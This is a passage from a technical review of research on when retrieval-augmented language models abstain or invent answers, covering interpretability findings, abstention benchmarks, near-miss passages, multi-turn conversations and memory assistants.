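Here x is the model's internal state at one token, d is the direction that represents the feature, and α sets the strength of the change. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made Gemma 2 2B decline almost every question, including one about a well-known basketball player. Removing that feature's direction from the model's weights made it decline far less often. Strengthening the known-name feature had a smaller effect, but it could make Gemma invent an answer to a question it normally declined, such as one about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama.

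Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) reports a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. According to the summary in *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the model refuses by default, and features for known names suppress the refusal.

This mechanism can fail on a half-familiar name because recognising a name is different from knowing a particular fact about it. If the name is familiar enough to suppress the refusal, the model writes an answer of the right type, such as a date or a number, even if it never learned the correct one. Ferrando and colleagues counted a name as "known" if the model got two facts about it right, whatever else it got wrong. In the forum post's example, Gemma 2 2B was prompted in Arabic and confidently placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai. The name-recognition features worked as usual, but the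 stored fact was wrong.

The copper horse armor question may be another case. Minecraft and horse armor are both familiar, which could explain why Llama 3.3 70B answered 8 points from memory. This explanation is plausible but untested, because nobody has examined that model's features on this question.

The signal also has little effect on what a model reports about itself. Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma whether it was sure it knew each name, and it leaned towards "yes" even for unknown ones. Some detectors therefore read the internal signals instead of asking the model.

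These experiments show that familiarity features can cause the models studied to refuse to answer or to invent an answer, but not how many of a chatbot's false answers arise this way. The questions were also asked without retrieved passages, whereas a RAG prompt may repeat an obscure name many times.

### Copying from the prompt and recalling from memory

The model uses the same layers to copy from passages and to recall facts from training. Each layer has attention heads and a feed-forward part. An attention head moves information from one position in the text to another, so it can carry a date from a passage to the place where the model is writing its answer. The feed-forward part works on one position at a time, so it cannot retrieve information from the passages, but it can add stored information about a name that is already at that position.

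*The AI Hippocampus* (2026), a survey of memory in AI models, covers both research that locates stored facts mainly in the feed-forward layers and a rival view that attention matters more. The two parts work together. Ferrando and colleagues found that early attention heads in Gemma 2 gather a name into its last token. Later heads extract facts about the name and carry them to the end of the prompt, where the model writes its answer. These later heads attend less to unknown names, and strengthening the unknown-name feature reduces their attention further.

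*Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (2023) studied how a model's memory competes with its prompt by giving false statements about capital cities to Pythia and GPT-2, two older families of open models. The larger models tended to prefer the capital they had memorised. One attention head pushed the answer towards the memorised city, and another towards the city in the prompt. Multiplying the first head's output by −0.7 changed 86% of the memorised answers to the city in the prompt.

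*Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024) found groups of attention heads in the middle and later layers, which it calls memory heads and context heads. It locates the conflict between memory and context at the point where the heads' outputs combine. *To Copy or Not to Copy* (2026) found that making a model copy from its context is easier than making it recall from memory.

The division into two groups of heads is probably too simple. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes an experiment by other researchers in which heads switched roles after a slight change in how strongly the prompt contradicted the model's memory. Adjusting several heads together also did not always produce the sum of their separate effects. Adjusting a single head is therefore an unreliable way to make a model follow its documents.

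In the capital-city prompts, the model had two complete answers to choose from. When a search fails, the context heads have no correct answer to copy, so whatever the model recalls may have little competition. That would explain why the model falls back on memory, but it is an inference from experiments on conflicting answers. Near-miss passages also complicate this explanation, because they contain a wrong answer of the right type.

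### Instructions that assume an answer exists

A common form of RAG prompt instructs the model to "use the following context to answer" the question. The prompt is written as if the context always contains the answer, with no instruction for when it doesn't, so a model that replies that the answer is missing would not be following the prompt. A designer can add an instruction to decline in that case, but models differ greatly in whether they follow it.

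A test by do Rosario and colleagues included 18 questions whose answers were missing from the documents. They asked each question three times, for a total of 54 trials per product. They gave the products from OpenAI and Google the same instruction to rely on the documents, and included set wording for declining to answer.

| Product | Language model | Told to decline? | Answered anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
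| Google | Gemini 3 Flash | Yes | 98.1% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4 | Yes | 22.2% |
| CustomGPT.ai | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | No | 16.7% |

CustomGPT.ai's product did not accept the instruction in the same form, and the researchers discovered only afterwards that it had run without the sentence about declining. It still answered the fewest of these questions, although its difference from OpenAI's product could be due to chance. The instruction to decline was therefore not enough to stop Google's product from answering, and CustomGPT.ai's product could decline without it. Google's result fits the high guessing rate that Artificial Analysis measured for Gemini 3 Pro, a model of the same generation.

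The products also used different language models and search methods, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the instruction. Measuring that effect would require running the same model on the same passages and changing only the instruction's wording. Do Rosario and colleagues had written a stricter prompt but did not use it in the test. The claim that prompt wording is a cause is therefore based more on reasoning than on measurement.

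Part of the difficulty may be that an instruction to answer "if you know" doesn't specify how sure the model has to be. Kalai and colleagues suggest stating a confidence threshold t and the matching penalty, k = t/(1 − t), in each test question. For a threshold of 75%, the question would instruct the model to answer only if it is more than 75% confident, because a wrong answer loses 3 points. They propose this mainly for benchmarks, where it would give developers a reason to train models to decline. It works only if the model's confidence matches its accuracy, since a model that is 90% confident in answers that are right a third of the time would still give them.

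## Is a passage that nearly answers worse than no passage?

Researchers disagree about whether models are more or less likely to decline to answer when a failed search returns related passages than when they have no passages at all. Joren and colleagues (2024) reported that retrieval made models decline less often. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, also found that it made them decline less often, though the effect was smaller. Thakur and colleagues found that it made them decline much more often.

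| Study | Model | Declined without passages | Declined with passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joren and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.1% | 52% |
| Joren and colleagues | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 18.6% |
| Joren and colleagues | GPT-4o | 34.4% | 31.2% |
| Xie and colleagues | Average of nine models | 54.7% | 47.7% |
| Xie and colleagues | Llama 3.3 70B | 52.0% | 48.5% |
| Thakur and colleagues | Average of 40 configurations | 17.1% | 56.4% |
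| Thakur and colleagues | Llama 3.3 70B | 17.7% | 73.7% |

Both 2026 studies tested Llama 3.3 70B, and its results moved in opposite directions, so differences between models can't fully explain why the studies disagree. The studies also used different questions, prompts, passages and scoring rules.

### When search makes models decline less

The drops in abstention that Joren and colleagues reported are less worrying than they look, because every question in their datasets had an answer. Gemini's 100% abstention rate without context comes from FreshQA, a set of questions whose answers change over time. For these questions, the researchers supplied web pages that people had chosen to support the answers, and this context was sufficient 77.4% of the time. A model that declines every question without those pages but answers most with them is behaving roughly as a RAG designer would want. Joren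 and colleagues suggest that any context may raise a model's confidence, but they did not test this.

Rashtchian and Juan also report that Gemma answered 10.2% of questions incorrectly when given no context and 66.1% when given insufficient context. The first percentage is based on all the questions, while the second is based only on those for which the supplied text was insufficient. If those questions were harder than average, the comparison overstates the harm done by the passages.

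Joren and colleagues also tested five models on 115 hand-labelled examples. With sufficient context, the models declined to answer 2% to 11% of the time. With insufficient context, they declined more often, 50% to 73% of the time, but still gave wrong answers 15% to 40% of the time. The test had no condition without passages, so it can't show whether the passages did harm.

Xie and colleagues tested nine models on 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. A system should decline the unanswerable ones, each of which is paired with an answerable question of similar meaning and length. The models answered the questions with and without a search tool. With the tool, a model could search up to ten times, and each search returned three short Wikipedia passages.

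With search, average accuracy on answerable questions rose from 55.5% to 68.8%, while correct abstention on unanswerable ones fell from 54.7% to 47.7%. The paper's headline figures, a 24.0% gain and a 12.8% loss, are relative changes, equal to 13.3 and 7.0 percentage points. The individual models' abstention rates without search average 53.6%, not the published 54.7%, so the loss may be closer to six points.

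Most of that loss comes from one small model, Hermes3-3B, which fell from 60.8% to 27.5%. The average for the other eight fell only from 52.7% to 50.2%, and one of them, Kimi-K2, improved slightly. The table breaks down the results for those eight models by type of question.

| Why the question has no definite answer | Example | Declined without search | Declined with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows the answer | "Who won the 2030 World Cup in football?" | 63.1% | 63.5% |
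| It assumes something false | "How many eggs do tigers lay?" | 67.8% | 64.1% |
| It is ambiguous or incomplete | "What is the capital of Georgia?" | 27.1% | 23.2% |

Some striking individual failures don't show in these averages. Xie and colleagues asked Kimi-K2 for the latest coordinates of the lost city of Atlantis. Without search, it replied that nobody had verified a location. After one search, it named the Richat Structure, a rock formation in Mauritania, as the most promising site and gave its coordinates. The search had returned speculation about Atlantis, which gave the model the type of answer requested.

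### When search makes models decline more

The Minecraft test has 700 answerable questions and 300 unanswerable ones, which Thakur and colleagues designed to look alike. A language model wrote a short scenario from old wiki pages, such as a player riding a horse across the plains. A program then picked a passage related to the scenario, and the model wrote a question about a fact in it. For answerable questions, the passage came from the old pages in the search collection, and for unanswerable ones, from one of 170 pages that wiki contributors created after the collection's cut-off date.

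A second language model checked that the old pages answered the first group of questions but not the second, and the researchers reviewed all the unanswerable questions by hand. They also trained a simple classifier to separate the groups by phrasing alone, ignoring the names of items in the game. It scored 0.57, where 0.5 is chance, so a model could learn little about a question's group from its phrasing.

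Some models might have been trained on the newer wiki pages, so the researchers also asked the unanswerable questions without retrieval. GPT-OSS 120B, whose training data predates those pages, scored 19.8%, presumably by applying older game rules to new items. No other model scored higher, so the researchers found no sign that the newer pages had been in any model's training data.

They tested 27 models, 13 of which could run with step-by-step reasoning on or off, making 40 configurations. The table shows the average response to unanswerable questions.

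| Response | No search | One search | Up to three searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstained | 17.1% | 56.4% | 46.4% |
| Denied that the item exists | 32.4% | 13.8% | 17.5% |
| Gave an answer | 50.5% | 29.8% | 36.1% |

One search significantly raised correct abstention in 38 of the 40 configurations and significantly lowered it in none. The models also attempted more of the answerable questions (97.3%, up from 90.6%), so greater caution alone does not explain the increase. Their accuracy on those questions rose from 24.3% to 68.5%. With passages in the prompt, the models were much better at identifying which questions they could answer.

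### More searching and closer passages

Part of this benefit disappeared when the system could search up to three times, with the model judging whether its passages were sufficient and writing follow-up queries if they weren't. Correct abstention fell significantly in 30 of the 40 configurations compared with a single search, while average accuracy on answerable questions rose by less than one point, to 69.3%.

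One question in the test asks for the types of Sulfur Cube, a creature that Minecraft's developers added after the cut-off. It has twelve. GPT-OSS 120B gave three different responses:

- With no search, it invented three types: normal, charged and explosive.
- After one search, it replied that the context did not contain the answer.
- After further searches, it found the page on the Magma Cube, an older creature. It replied that people sometimes call this a Sulfur Cube and that it comes in three sizes.

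The page on the Magma Cube nearly answers the question, and the model used it by treating the two creatures as the same. But Thakur and colleagues could not establish that such passages caused the overall decline. Repeated searching also gives the model more text, changes the queries, and adds a step in which the model assesses its own context.

They did test the amount of text separately. Across 11 models, the average rate of correct abstention was 56.8% with five passages from one search, 51.7% with ten, and 44.9% with repeated searching. Across another set of eight models, correct abstention fell from 58.5% with one passage to 49.9% with ten, while accuracy on answerable questions rose from 54.7% to 72.2%. Adding passages to improve accuracy may therefore also lead to more unsupported answers.

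More elaborate search had a similar effect. The researchers compared several methods on 12 models, with five passages each time:

| Search method | Correct abstention |
|---|---|
| Keywords only | 59.4% |
| Keywords and embeddings combined | 54.7% |
| Embeddings only | 52.2% |
| Combined, with query rewriting and reranking | 49.8% |

Query rewriting uses a language model to turn the user's question into several short searches, and reranking re-sorts the results. Adding both to the plain combined search lowered abstention for all 12 models and raised average accuracy from 70.1% to 71.4%. The individual differences were small, and only 3 of the 60 comparisons between methods were statistically significant on their own, so the evidence rests on the consistent direction of the differences across models.

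A likely explanation is that when the answer is missing, a better search engine finds passages that come closer to answering the question. Thakur and colleagues did not measure how close the passages were, but another of their experiments supports this explanation. They removed the opening scenarios from the questions and repeated the test on ten models. Correct abstention rose from 50.9% to 57.4%, and every model improved. With the scenario included, the search had often returned the passages used to write it, which were on a familiar subject but lacked the answer. But removing the scenario also shortened the question that the model read, which could explain some of the improvement.

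Xie and colleagues found a similar result when they changed the collection being searched. Six models abstained 50.2% of the time with current Wikipedia passages, 50.1% with a noisy collection of web text that excluded Wikipedia, and 46.5% with live web search. Poor passages did little harm on average, and live search, the source with the most material, did the most harm. The researchers suggest that the web's mixture of claims makes unanswerable questions harder to recognise.

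Some researchers use the term over-searching for continuing to search after it has stopped helping. When they raised the search limit for OpenAI's o4-mini from zero to 19, its rate of correctly declining to answer fell from 52.3% to 46.3%. Its accuracy on answerable questions stopped improving after about seven searches.

### Reasoning, model size and premise denial

On the Minecraft questions without search, switching on step-by-step reasoning lowered correct abstention significantly for 8 of the 13 models that had the option, and by 14 percentage points on average. It did not significantly raise correct abstention for any model.

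Of the abstentions lost with reasoning, 54.6% became premise denials, such as the reply that copper horse armor is not a recognised item, and the rest became attempted answers. If premise denials counted as abstentions, the average fall in abstentions would disappear. Reasoning therefore changed the way the models failed to answer more than it changed how often they answered.

With one search, reasoning made almost no difference on average, because the six Qwen3 models gained an average of 11.6 points while the other seven models lost an average of 11.6. When Xie and colleagues increased o4-mini's reasoning effort from low to high, correct abstention fell only slightly, from 46.6% to 45.4%.

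Among the 20 open models in the Minecraft test, larger models tended to answer more of the answerable questions correctly, but they were no better at abstaining when they should. Release date made no significant difference either. With one search, correct abstention rates ranged from 13.0% for Qwen3-Next 80B to 87.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning off.

Gemini's high rate had a drawback, as it attempted only 78.7% of the answerable questions. In one case, it declined to name the creature that frightens cave spiders, although its top passage contained the answer, armadillos. With reasoning off, Gemma 4 31B had a better balance, abstaining on 83.3% of the unanswerable questions and attempting 95.7% of the answerable ones.

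Comparisons between models depend heavily on how researchers treat premise denials. With one search, Cohere's Command A abstained on 69.7% of the unanswerable questions, while the Qwen3.5 models averaged 35.1%. Counting premise denials as abstentions would put the two almost level, at 72.0% and 73.9%. It would also make newer models look better than older ones, because the newer models deny premises more often.

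Thakur and colleagues did not warn in their prompt that the game might contain newer items, and they did not test whether doing so would reduce premise denials.

### Missing evidence and misleading evidence

*Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (Setiawan, 2026) compared passages that lack the answer with passages that support a wrong one, using the same questions for both. It took the questions from Natural Questions and from HotpotQA, where a typical question requires facts from two passages. It tested Phi-4-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, which have between 3.8 and 8 billion parameters.

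In the missing condition, the model received five passages that the search had ranked highly but that did not contain the answer. In the misleading condition, one of the five had originally contained the answer, but Setiawan's program had replaced that answer with a plausible alternative. For example, in one passage the program changed the singer of "I'm Gonna Run Away from You" from Tami Lynn to Anne Archer. The program could make a clean replacement for 532 of the 1,000 questions.

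The table shows how often the models answered when Setiawan wanted them to abstain, averaged over the three models and two datasets.

| Instruction | Missing evidence | Misleading evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Use only the passages | 6% | 58.2% |
| Also abstain if they lack enough information | Under 1% | 41.6% |
| Reason about whether they are sufficient, then decide | 0% | 37.8% |

With the explicit instruction to abstain, no model answered more than 3% of the questions in either dataset when evidence was missing. When one passage supported a wrong answer, the share of questions answered ranged from 13.6% for Phi on HotpotQA to 74.3% for Llama on Natural Questions. Of these answers, 63% repeated the planted error and 3% were correct.

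The missing condition directly tests near-miss passages, because all five passages were related to the question. Under strict instructions, even these small models rarely answered. This may be partly because the required output format made them choose between "answer" and "abstain", a reminder that a chatbot writing free text doesn't get.

The misleading passage, by contrast, meets Joren and colleagues' definition of sufficient context, because it supports a definite answer. A model that names Anne Archer has followed the instruction to use only the passages and to abstain if they lack enough information. Setiawan counts this answer as a failure, and also a correct answer from memory, because the aim was to test whether a model would notice unreliable evidence. The result shows that telling a model to abstain when information is insufficient does not protect against false documents, but not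 that the models ignored the instruction.

Setiawan compared each answer with the model's own memory by asking the question again without passages, and made the system abstain if the model confidently gave a different answer. This reduced answers based on misleading evidence to 13.3%, but it also cut the share of questions that the system answered from good passages from 79.3% to 33.4%. Memory was an unreliable check because the models answered only 12.0% of these questions correctly without passages.

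The models were much less likely to accept the false passage on HotpotQA than on Natural Questions. Setiawan suggests that replacing one name can break the chain of facts that a HotpotQA question depends on, which makes the error easier to notice. This hypothesis is consistent with the idea that a passage does the most harm when its wrong answer fits the question well.

Many near-misses fall between the two conditions. The Magma Cube page contains no false statement and does not mention Sulfur Cubes, so the evidence is missing. But it gives a count of types for a similar creature, and if the model confuses the two creatures, the page has the same effect as a misleading passage. A page on diamond horse armor could mislead the model in the same way.

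### Why the studies disagree

The type of question probably explains much of the conflict. A model can spot the problem in many of Xie and colleagues' questions before it reads any passages. For example, it can tell that nobody has won the 2030 World Cup, or that tigers don't lay eggs. Search can add little to that judgment, but it may return something that looks like an answer.

A question about copper horse armor gives no such sign. Without passages, the model has to judge whether it knows the fact, which models do poorly. A wiki passage that lists the other kinds of horse armor shows the model that copper is missing, so here a passage that nearly answers is useful evidence. This explanation is an inference, because none of these studies tested the same models on both types of question under the same conditions.

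The starting abstention rate also matters. Gemini 1.5 Pro declined every question without context, so its rate could only fall, while the average rate in the Minecraft test was low enough to rise substantially. But this can't explain the whole difference. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite abstained on 56.7% of the Minecraft questions without search, above the average in Xie and colleagues' test, and its rate still rose to 77.7% with one search.

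Prompts have a large effect on whether models abstain. Xie and colleagues kept the same models and search tool but added a warning that the question might be unanswerable and permission to reply "I don't know". Across six models, the average rate of correct abstention rose from 50.2% to 60.2%, while accuracy on answerable questions fell from 71.4% to 69.9%.

Thakur and colleagues tried a stricter prompt that allowed answers only from the context, and gave each model one passage per question. The models declined 93% to 99% of unanswerable questions, but also 33% to 78% of answerable ones. For more than half of the answerable questions, the passage was not the one the question came from, so a model that followed the instruction often had to decline.

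In their main test, the prompt told models to decline when they lacked the answer, both with and without passages, so the presence of that instruction can't explain why retrieval helped. Its wording might have contributed. With passages, models were told to reply that "the provided context does not contain the answer", which they can check by reading the prompt. Without passages, they were told to reply "I do not know the answer", which requires them to assess their own memory. Nobody has tested whether this difference matters.

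The scoring rules also differ. Xie and colleagues count rejecting a premise as a correct abstention, which is reasonable when the premise is false. Thakur and colleagues do not, because their premises are true. Accepting premise denials would change the size of the effect in the Minecraft test but not its direction. The average would still rise with one search, from 49.5% to 70.2%, and fall to 63.9% with repeated searching.

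The effect of a passage's closeness to an answer is the least certain. The results for longer lists of passages and more elaborate search suggest that models abstain less when near-miss passages are closer to an answer. Setiawan also cites a 2024 study of science questions by Wen, Howe and Wang, in which replacing a good passage with irrelevant text sometimes improved abstention. None of the studies compared here tested closeness directly by varying only how closely the passages resemble an answer while holding the question, prompt and number of passages constant. Even so, in the Minecraft test, the average model abstained far more often with near-miss passages than with none, including after repeated searching.

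### Passages that give a reason to abstain

Some passages contain evidence that a question has no known answer. Xie and colleagues used a language model to identify these passages among the search results for unanswerable questions. The six models they examined abstained 89% to 99% of the time when every retrieved passage contained such evidence, but 16% to 20% of the time when none did. Such passages made up only 13% to 22% of those retrieved for unanswerable questions, because people mostly write about what they know.

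This comparison does not prove that the passages caused the models to abstain. A famous unsolved problem is likely to have pages that describe it as unsolved, but a model may also recognise it without reading them. To test the passages' effect, the researchers had a language model write ten short documents for each question, explaining why the information was unavailable, and added them to the search collection.

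The average rate of correct abstention rose from 50.2% to 53.8%, and accuracy on answerable questions barely changed. The researchers suspect that the new documents often ranked too low to reach the model, or that other passages outnumbered them. If so, such a passage helps more than these figures show when the model reads it.

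## What goes wrong over several turns of conversation?

People leave out what they have already said in a conversation, which can make a search fail even when the documents contain the answer. *MTRAG* (Katsis, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks who Apple's chief executive is, learns that it is Tim Cook, and then types "its address?" A retriever that receives only those two words has nothing to connect them with Apple. A keyword search looks for "its" and "address", which appear in a huge number of documents, and an embedding search returns passages about addresses in general.

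### Turning a follow-up into a full question

The usual remedy is query rewriting, in which a language model reads the conversation and turns the latest message into a question that makes sense on its own. Here the model has to work out that "its" refers to the company before writing "What is the address of Apple Inc?" The retriever searches with that question, and the generator receives the passages it finds along with the conversation.

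Suppose the model instead wrote "What is Tim Cook's address?", since his name came up last. The retriever would return passages about Cook, and the search would fail even though the documents contain the answer to the user's question. The generator still has the conversation in its input, so it might interpret the question correctly and supply the address of Apple's headquarters from memory. That address would probably be right, but one recalled for a small supplier probably wouldn't be. The user would normally see neither the rewritten question nor the failed search.

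Searching with the whole conversation avoids the need for a rewrite, but Katsis and colleagues found that it worked less well than searching with the last message alone and often returned the same passages repeatedly. *Better Retrievers, Worse Labels* (Kochergin and Konovalov, 2026) reports the opposite for RECOR, a set of conversations that each expand one question into three to five short turns. A keyword search with only the latest turn put at least one of the right documents in the top five 28% of the time, and adding the earlier turns raised this to 65%. Whether earlier turns help probably depends on how much the conversation changes topic. RECOR's conversations stay close to one question, so the earlier words remain useful, whereas Katsis and colleagues asked people to write questions that needed new passages as the conversation went on.

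Searching with a rewritten query worked better than searching with the last message alone for every retriever the IBM researchers tested. The table shows recall for Elser, Elastic's retriever, on MTRAG and its successor, *MTRAG-UN* (Rosenthal, Katsis and colleagues, 2026). Recall here is the share of the passages marked as relevant that appear in the top five results.

| Questions | Last message only | Rewritten question |
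|---|---|---|
| MTRAG, all | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| MTRAG-UN, question makes sense alone | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| MTRAG-UN, question depends on earlier turns | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Rewriting even helped with questions that made sense alone, perhaps because the model added details of the topic.

A rewrite can also lose a condition that the user set several turns earlier. To compensate, Lupart, Mekonnen and colleagues (2026), in *uva-irlab-conv at SemEval-2026 Task 8*, had GPT-4.1 re-sort the top 20 passages using the full conversation. This improved the choice of first passage but made no difference to the overall quality of the top five passages, which were the ones given to their generator.

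### Why later searches find less

For MTRAG, annotators held 110 conversations with a working RAG chatbot, averaging 7.7 turns each. They used four collections: Wikipedia pages, posts from a personal finance forum, US government websites and a cloud provider's technical documentation. At each turn, they corrected the set of retrieved passages and the chatbot's answer before continuing. The benchmark has 842 test tasks, each consisting of one question and everything before it in the conversation.

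With rewritten questions, Elser's recall was 0.89 on the first turn and 0.47 on later ones. Pronouns and missing names explain little of this fall, because recall was only 0.48 even for later questions that made sense alone, compared with 0.42 for those that didn't. The test's design may explain more. Many opening questions came from existing question sets or from a document chosen in advance. For later turns, the annotators were supposed to vary the passages, perhaps more than ordinary users would, and could search for ones that the chatbot had missed.

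A recall of 0.47 also doesn't mean that 53% of the searches failed. Answerable questions had 2.8 relevant passages on average, and one may be enough. Annotators also miss some relevant passages. Kochergin and Konovalov took searches that had returned none of the marked documents and had language models judge whether the retrieved text contained the answer. On RECOR, the models found the answer in 28% of these apparent failures with the weakest retriever and 72% with the strongest. The effect on MTRAG was smaller but went in the same direction.

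Lupart and colleagues found no clear decline in retrieval as conversations got longer. They used a stronger retriever and reranker than the IBM researchers, and different test conversations, so it's unclear which of these made the difference. At least some of the loss on later turns therefore seems avoidable.

Company documents may be harder to search. MTRAG-UN added web pages from banks and telecoms firms, and recall was 0.32 and 0.39 on these, against an average of 0.52 on the other collections. Rosenthal and colleagues note that different companies have very similar pages about current accounts or credit card offers. If a user names a bank in the first turn and later asks "Is there a monthly fee?", a rewritten query that omits the bank's name could retrieve a near-miss passage giving a competitor's fee.

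### Follow-up questions that the documents can't answer

Early work showed that retrieval makes a conversational model invent less. For *Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation* (Shuster, Poff and colleagues, 2021), researchers from the same lab checked 100 replies from each of several versions of a small chatbot. Without retrieval, 68.2% of the replies contained something false. In one, the chatbot named "Love Me Do", a Beatles song, as a favourite Elvis Presley album from 1999. With retrieval, the share fell to between 7.9% and 21.5%, depending on the design. Retrieving 25 documents instead of five raised the best version's rate from 7.9% to 19.8%. The paper does not report separate rates for failed searches.

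MTRAG separates out the questions that its documents can't answer, but there are only about 55 of them. Katsis and colleagues tested nine 2024 models on these questions and found that performance dropped sharply. GPT-4o and the largest Llama 3.1 model scored low, but still much better than models from other developers. The two smaller Llama models scored higher, but only because they said "I don't know" too often, even when they had the answer.

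On a subset of 426 tasks, the researchers also measured how often each model correctly decided whether to answer. Seven of the nine models scored between 86% and 89% when they had the correct passages. A model that never declined would score about the same, 87%, assuming the subset includes all 55 or so unanswerable questions.

MTRAG-UN, from February 2026, has 666 tasks, each taken from a different conversation. In 28% of them, the documents contain only part of the answer or none of it, up from 15% in MTRAG. Most of the 13 models that Rosenthal and colleagues tested still did worse on unanswerable questions, but DeepSeek-V3 and the two GPT-OSS models often declined correctly. The prompt was almost the same as before, including the instruction to say "I do not have specific information" when the documents lack the answer, so the improvement probably comes from the models. When a question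 was vague, the models still did poorly and tended to guess what the user meant instead of asking.

This result is less reassuring for a chatbot with a real search engine. In the test that compared answerable and unanswerable questions, the models received only the passages that annotators had marked as relevant, so they received none for an unanswerable question. An empty list strongly suggests that the question can't be answered, but search by meaning doesn't normally return an empty list. When repeated searches in the Minecraft test found a related page that didn't contain the answer, GPT-OSS 120B answered from it.

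Teams in SemEval-2026 Task 8, a competition that used the MTRAG format, also noticed this hint, according to Kochergin and Konovalov. The competition had separate rankings for finding passages, for answering from the correct passages and for doing both. According to IBM's *MTRAGEval* page, the organisers did not tell systems which questions were unanswerable. But one track supplied the correct passages, so a system could have spotted the unanswerable questions by checking whether it had received any.

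A system that retrieves well can still score poorly if it answers questions it should decline. Lupart and colleagues' system ranked 2nd of 38 in retrieval, but 23rd of 26 when answering from the correct passages and 20th of 29 when answering from its own search results. They attribute the low rankings mainly to having no explicit method for unanswerable questions. Under the official rules, an answer to such a question scores 0 and a refusal scores 1. The full system's combined score was 0.49 under these rules and 0.56 without them.

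Their system mostly did not invent facts on these questions and stayed fairly close to the retrieved text, but it did not always say that the answer was missing. A user who asks about a fee and gets an accurate paragraph about the account's other features still doesn't know whether the documents give the fee.

The official scoring also has problems. Kochergin and Konovalov cite one competitor's complaint that it penalises cautious answers even when the documents support them. They also cite the organisers' report that 27 systems found relevant passages for one supposedly unanswerable question. Their own example, from RECOR, is a question about why glucose meters detect glucose but not sucrose. The retriever found a document explaining that the enzyme in the meter reacts only with glucose, but that document was labelled irrelevant. A system scored by those labels would gain credit for refusing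 to answer.

### When an invented answer becomes part of the history

A chatbot normally sends the conversation so far to the generator with each new question, so later answers can be based on earlier ones. Suppose the Minecraft player has read Llama 3.3 70B's reply that copper horse armor gives 8 points of protection, and now asks "Is that better than gold?" The retriever can find a passage that gives golden horse armor 7 points. The model compares this with the 8 in its earlier reply and answers yes. The true figure for copper is 4, so the answer is wrong, even though one of the numbers comes from a document. If the reply cites that document, the player has even less reason to doubt it.

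A check on the second answer might not catch the error. Katsis and colleagues count an answer as faithful if it agrees with the passages or with earlier turns. That rule makes sense for MTRAG, where annotators had already corrected the chatbot's replies, but in a live conversation the invented 8 would count as support.

These repairs also limit what MTRAG can show about conversations. Annotators edited the reply in 92% of turns, so the models almost always continued from a history that a person had corrected. RECOR's conversations likewise contain the reference answers to earlier questions. Scores on later turns therefore measure how well a model does when the earlier answers are correct, and a chatbot that has to continue from its own mistakes may do worse.

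*RaguTeam at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (2026) lists unsupported continuation from earlier dialogue among the difficulties of such systems, but few studies measure it directly. The closest is *RAG-DIVE* (2026), in which a language model plays the user and adapts its questions to the RAG system's replies. Two people checked 200 of these turns, and each judged 12.5% of the questions unanswerable from the source document. These questions typically arose when the RAG system introduced something and the simulated user accepted it and asked a plausible follow-up, so that the conversation drifted away from the document.

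This shows how one reply can lead to an unanswerable question. It doesn't show how often the system then invented a second answer, and some of what the system introduced may have been true. A direct test would put a false answer into the conversation history and compare the model's next reply with its reply after a correct answer or a refusal. None of the studies discussed here ran this test.

Xie and colleagues tested how earlier questions affect a model's abstention on a later one, using GPT-4o-mini with a search tool. They kept the final question the same and varied the earlier questions, in conversations of one to nine turns. When all the earlier questions were unanswerable, the model's rate of correct abstention on the final question stayed stable or rose slightly as the conversation got longer. The rate fell when the earlier questions were all answerable or a random mixture of the two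 types.

Length alone can't explain the fall, since equally long conversations full of unanswerable questions did not cause one. The researchers suggest that the model continues the pattern of the conversation, so a run of successful answers encourages another answer. If so, a chatbot would be most likely to guess right after a run of useful answers. But the experiment tested only one small model from 2024, and it varied the type of earlier question, not whether the earlier answers were true.

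### Assistants that search past conversations

Some assistants keep records of what a user has told them and search these in later conversations, so an invented fact can outlast the conversation in which it first appeared. The facts these assistants need are mostly private, such as what the user's doctor said last week.

*REMORA* (Jawaid, Uddin and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant for people with memory loss that records speech, with consent, and answers questions about it. In one example, a user asks "What did we decide about the lease?" when the assistant never recorded such a conversation. The search still returns its best-ranked records.

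An invented answer is especially harmful here because the user may have no way to check it. Someone can look up a claim about Apple, but there is usually no outside source for what was said in their own kitchen, and the assistant is supposed to make up for what they forget. The researchers therefore instruct the model to answer only from the records and otherwise decline. They acknowledge that this still depends on the model's judgement, and that requiring a minimum retrieval score would give a stronger guarantee.

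*MEMGUARD* (Ha, Kim and colleagues, 2026) classifies the ways such an assistant can answer a question that the user's past conversations don't settle. The table gives the paper's examples of six of these ways.

| Stage | Error | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the record | Storing something nobody said | The user never mentions a job, but the record says they work at Google |
| Writing the record | Storing a guess as a fact | "Stressed at work lately" becomes an anxiety disorder |
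| Searching | Treating a related record as the answer | Asked for the user's blood type, the assistant finds a health check-up and answers O+ |
| Searching | Stretching partial evidence | A record of a chronic condition becomes "takes metformin daily" |
| Answering | Using general knowledge for a personal fact | Asked for the user's favourite book, the assistant finds nothing and names the bestseller *Atomic Habits* |
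| Answering | Filling the gap with no clear source | Asked how many siblings the user has, the assistant finds nothing and answers two |

Memory fallback is least useful in the favourite-book error, which the researchers call parametric memory intrusion. The model has never learned this user's favourite book, so it could only be right by luck, and the third factor in the risk formula is close to one.

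Ha and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to trace the causes of 300 wrong answers sampled from existing memory systems. In cases where the assistant should have declined to answer, they attribute 97.7% of the errors to the writing stage, so general knowledge replacing a personal fact could account for at most 2.3%.

However, the method probably overstates the share of writing errors. GPT-5.2 first checked whether any stored record, even one only loosely related to the false answer, could plausibly have led to it. If so, the error counted as a writing error. Every record that a search returns is also in the store, so this check could count later mistakes as writing errors. That could happen in the blood-type example, even though the record of the check-up is accurate and the mistake comes later.

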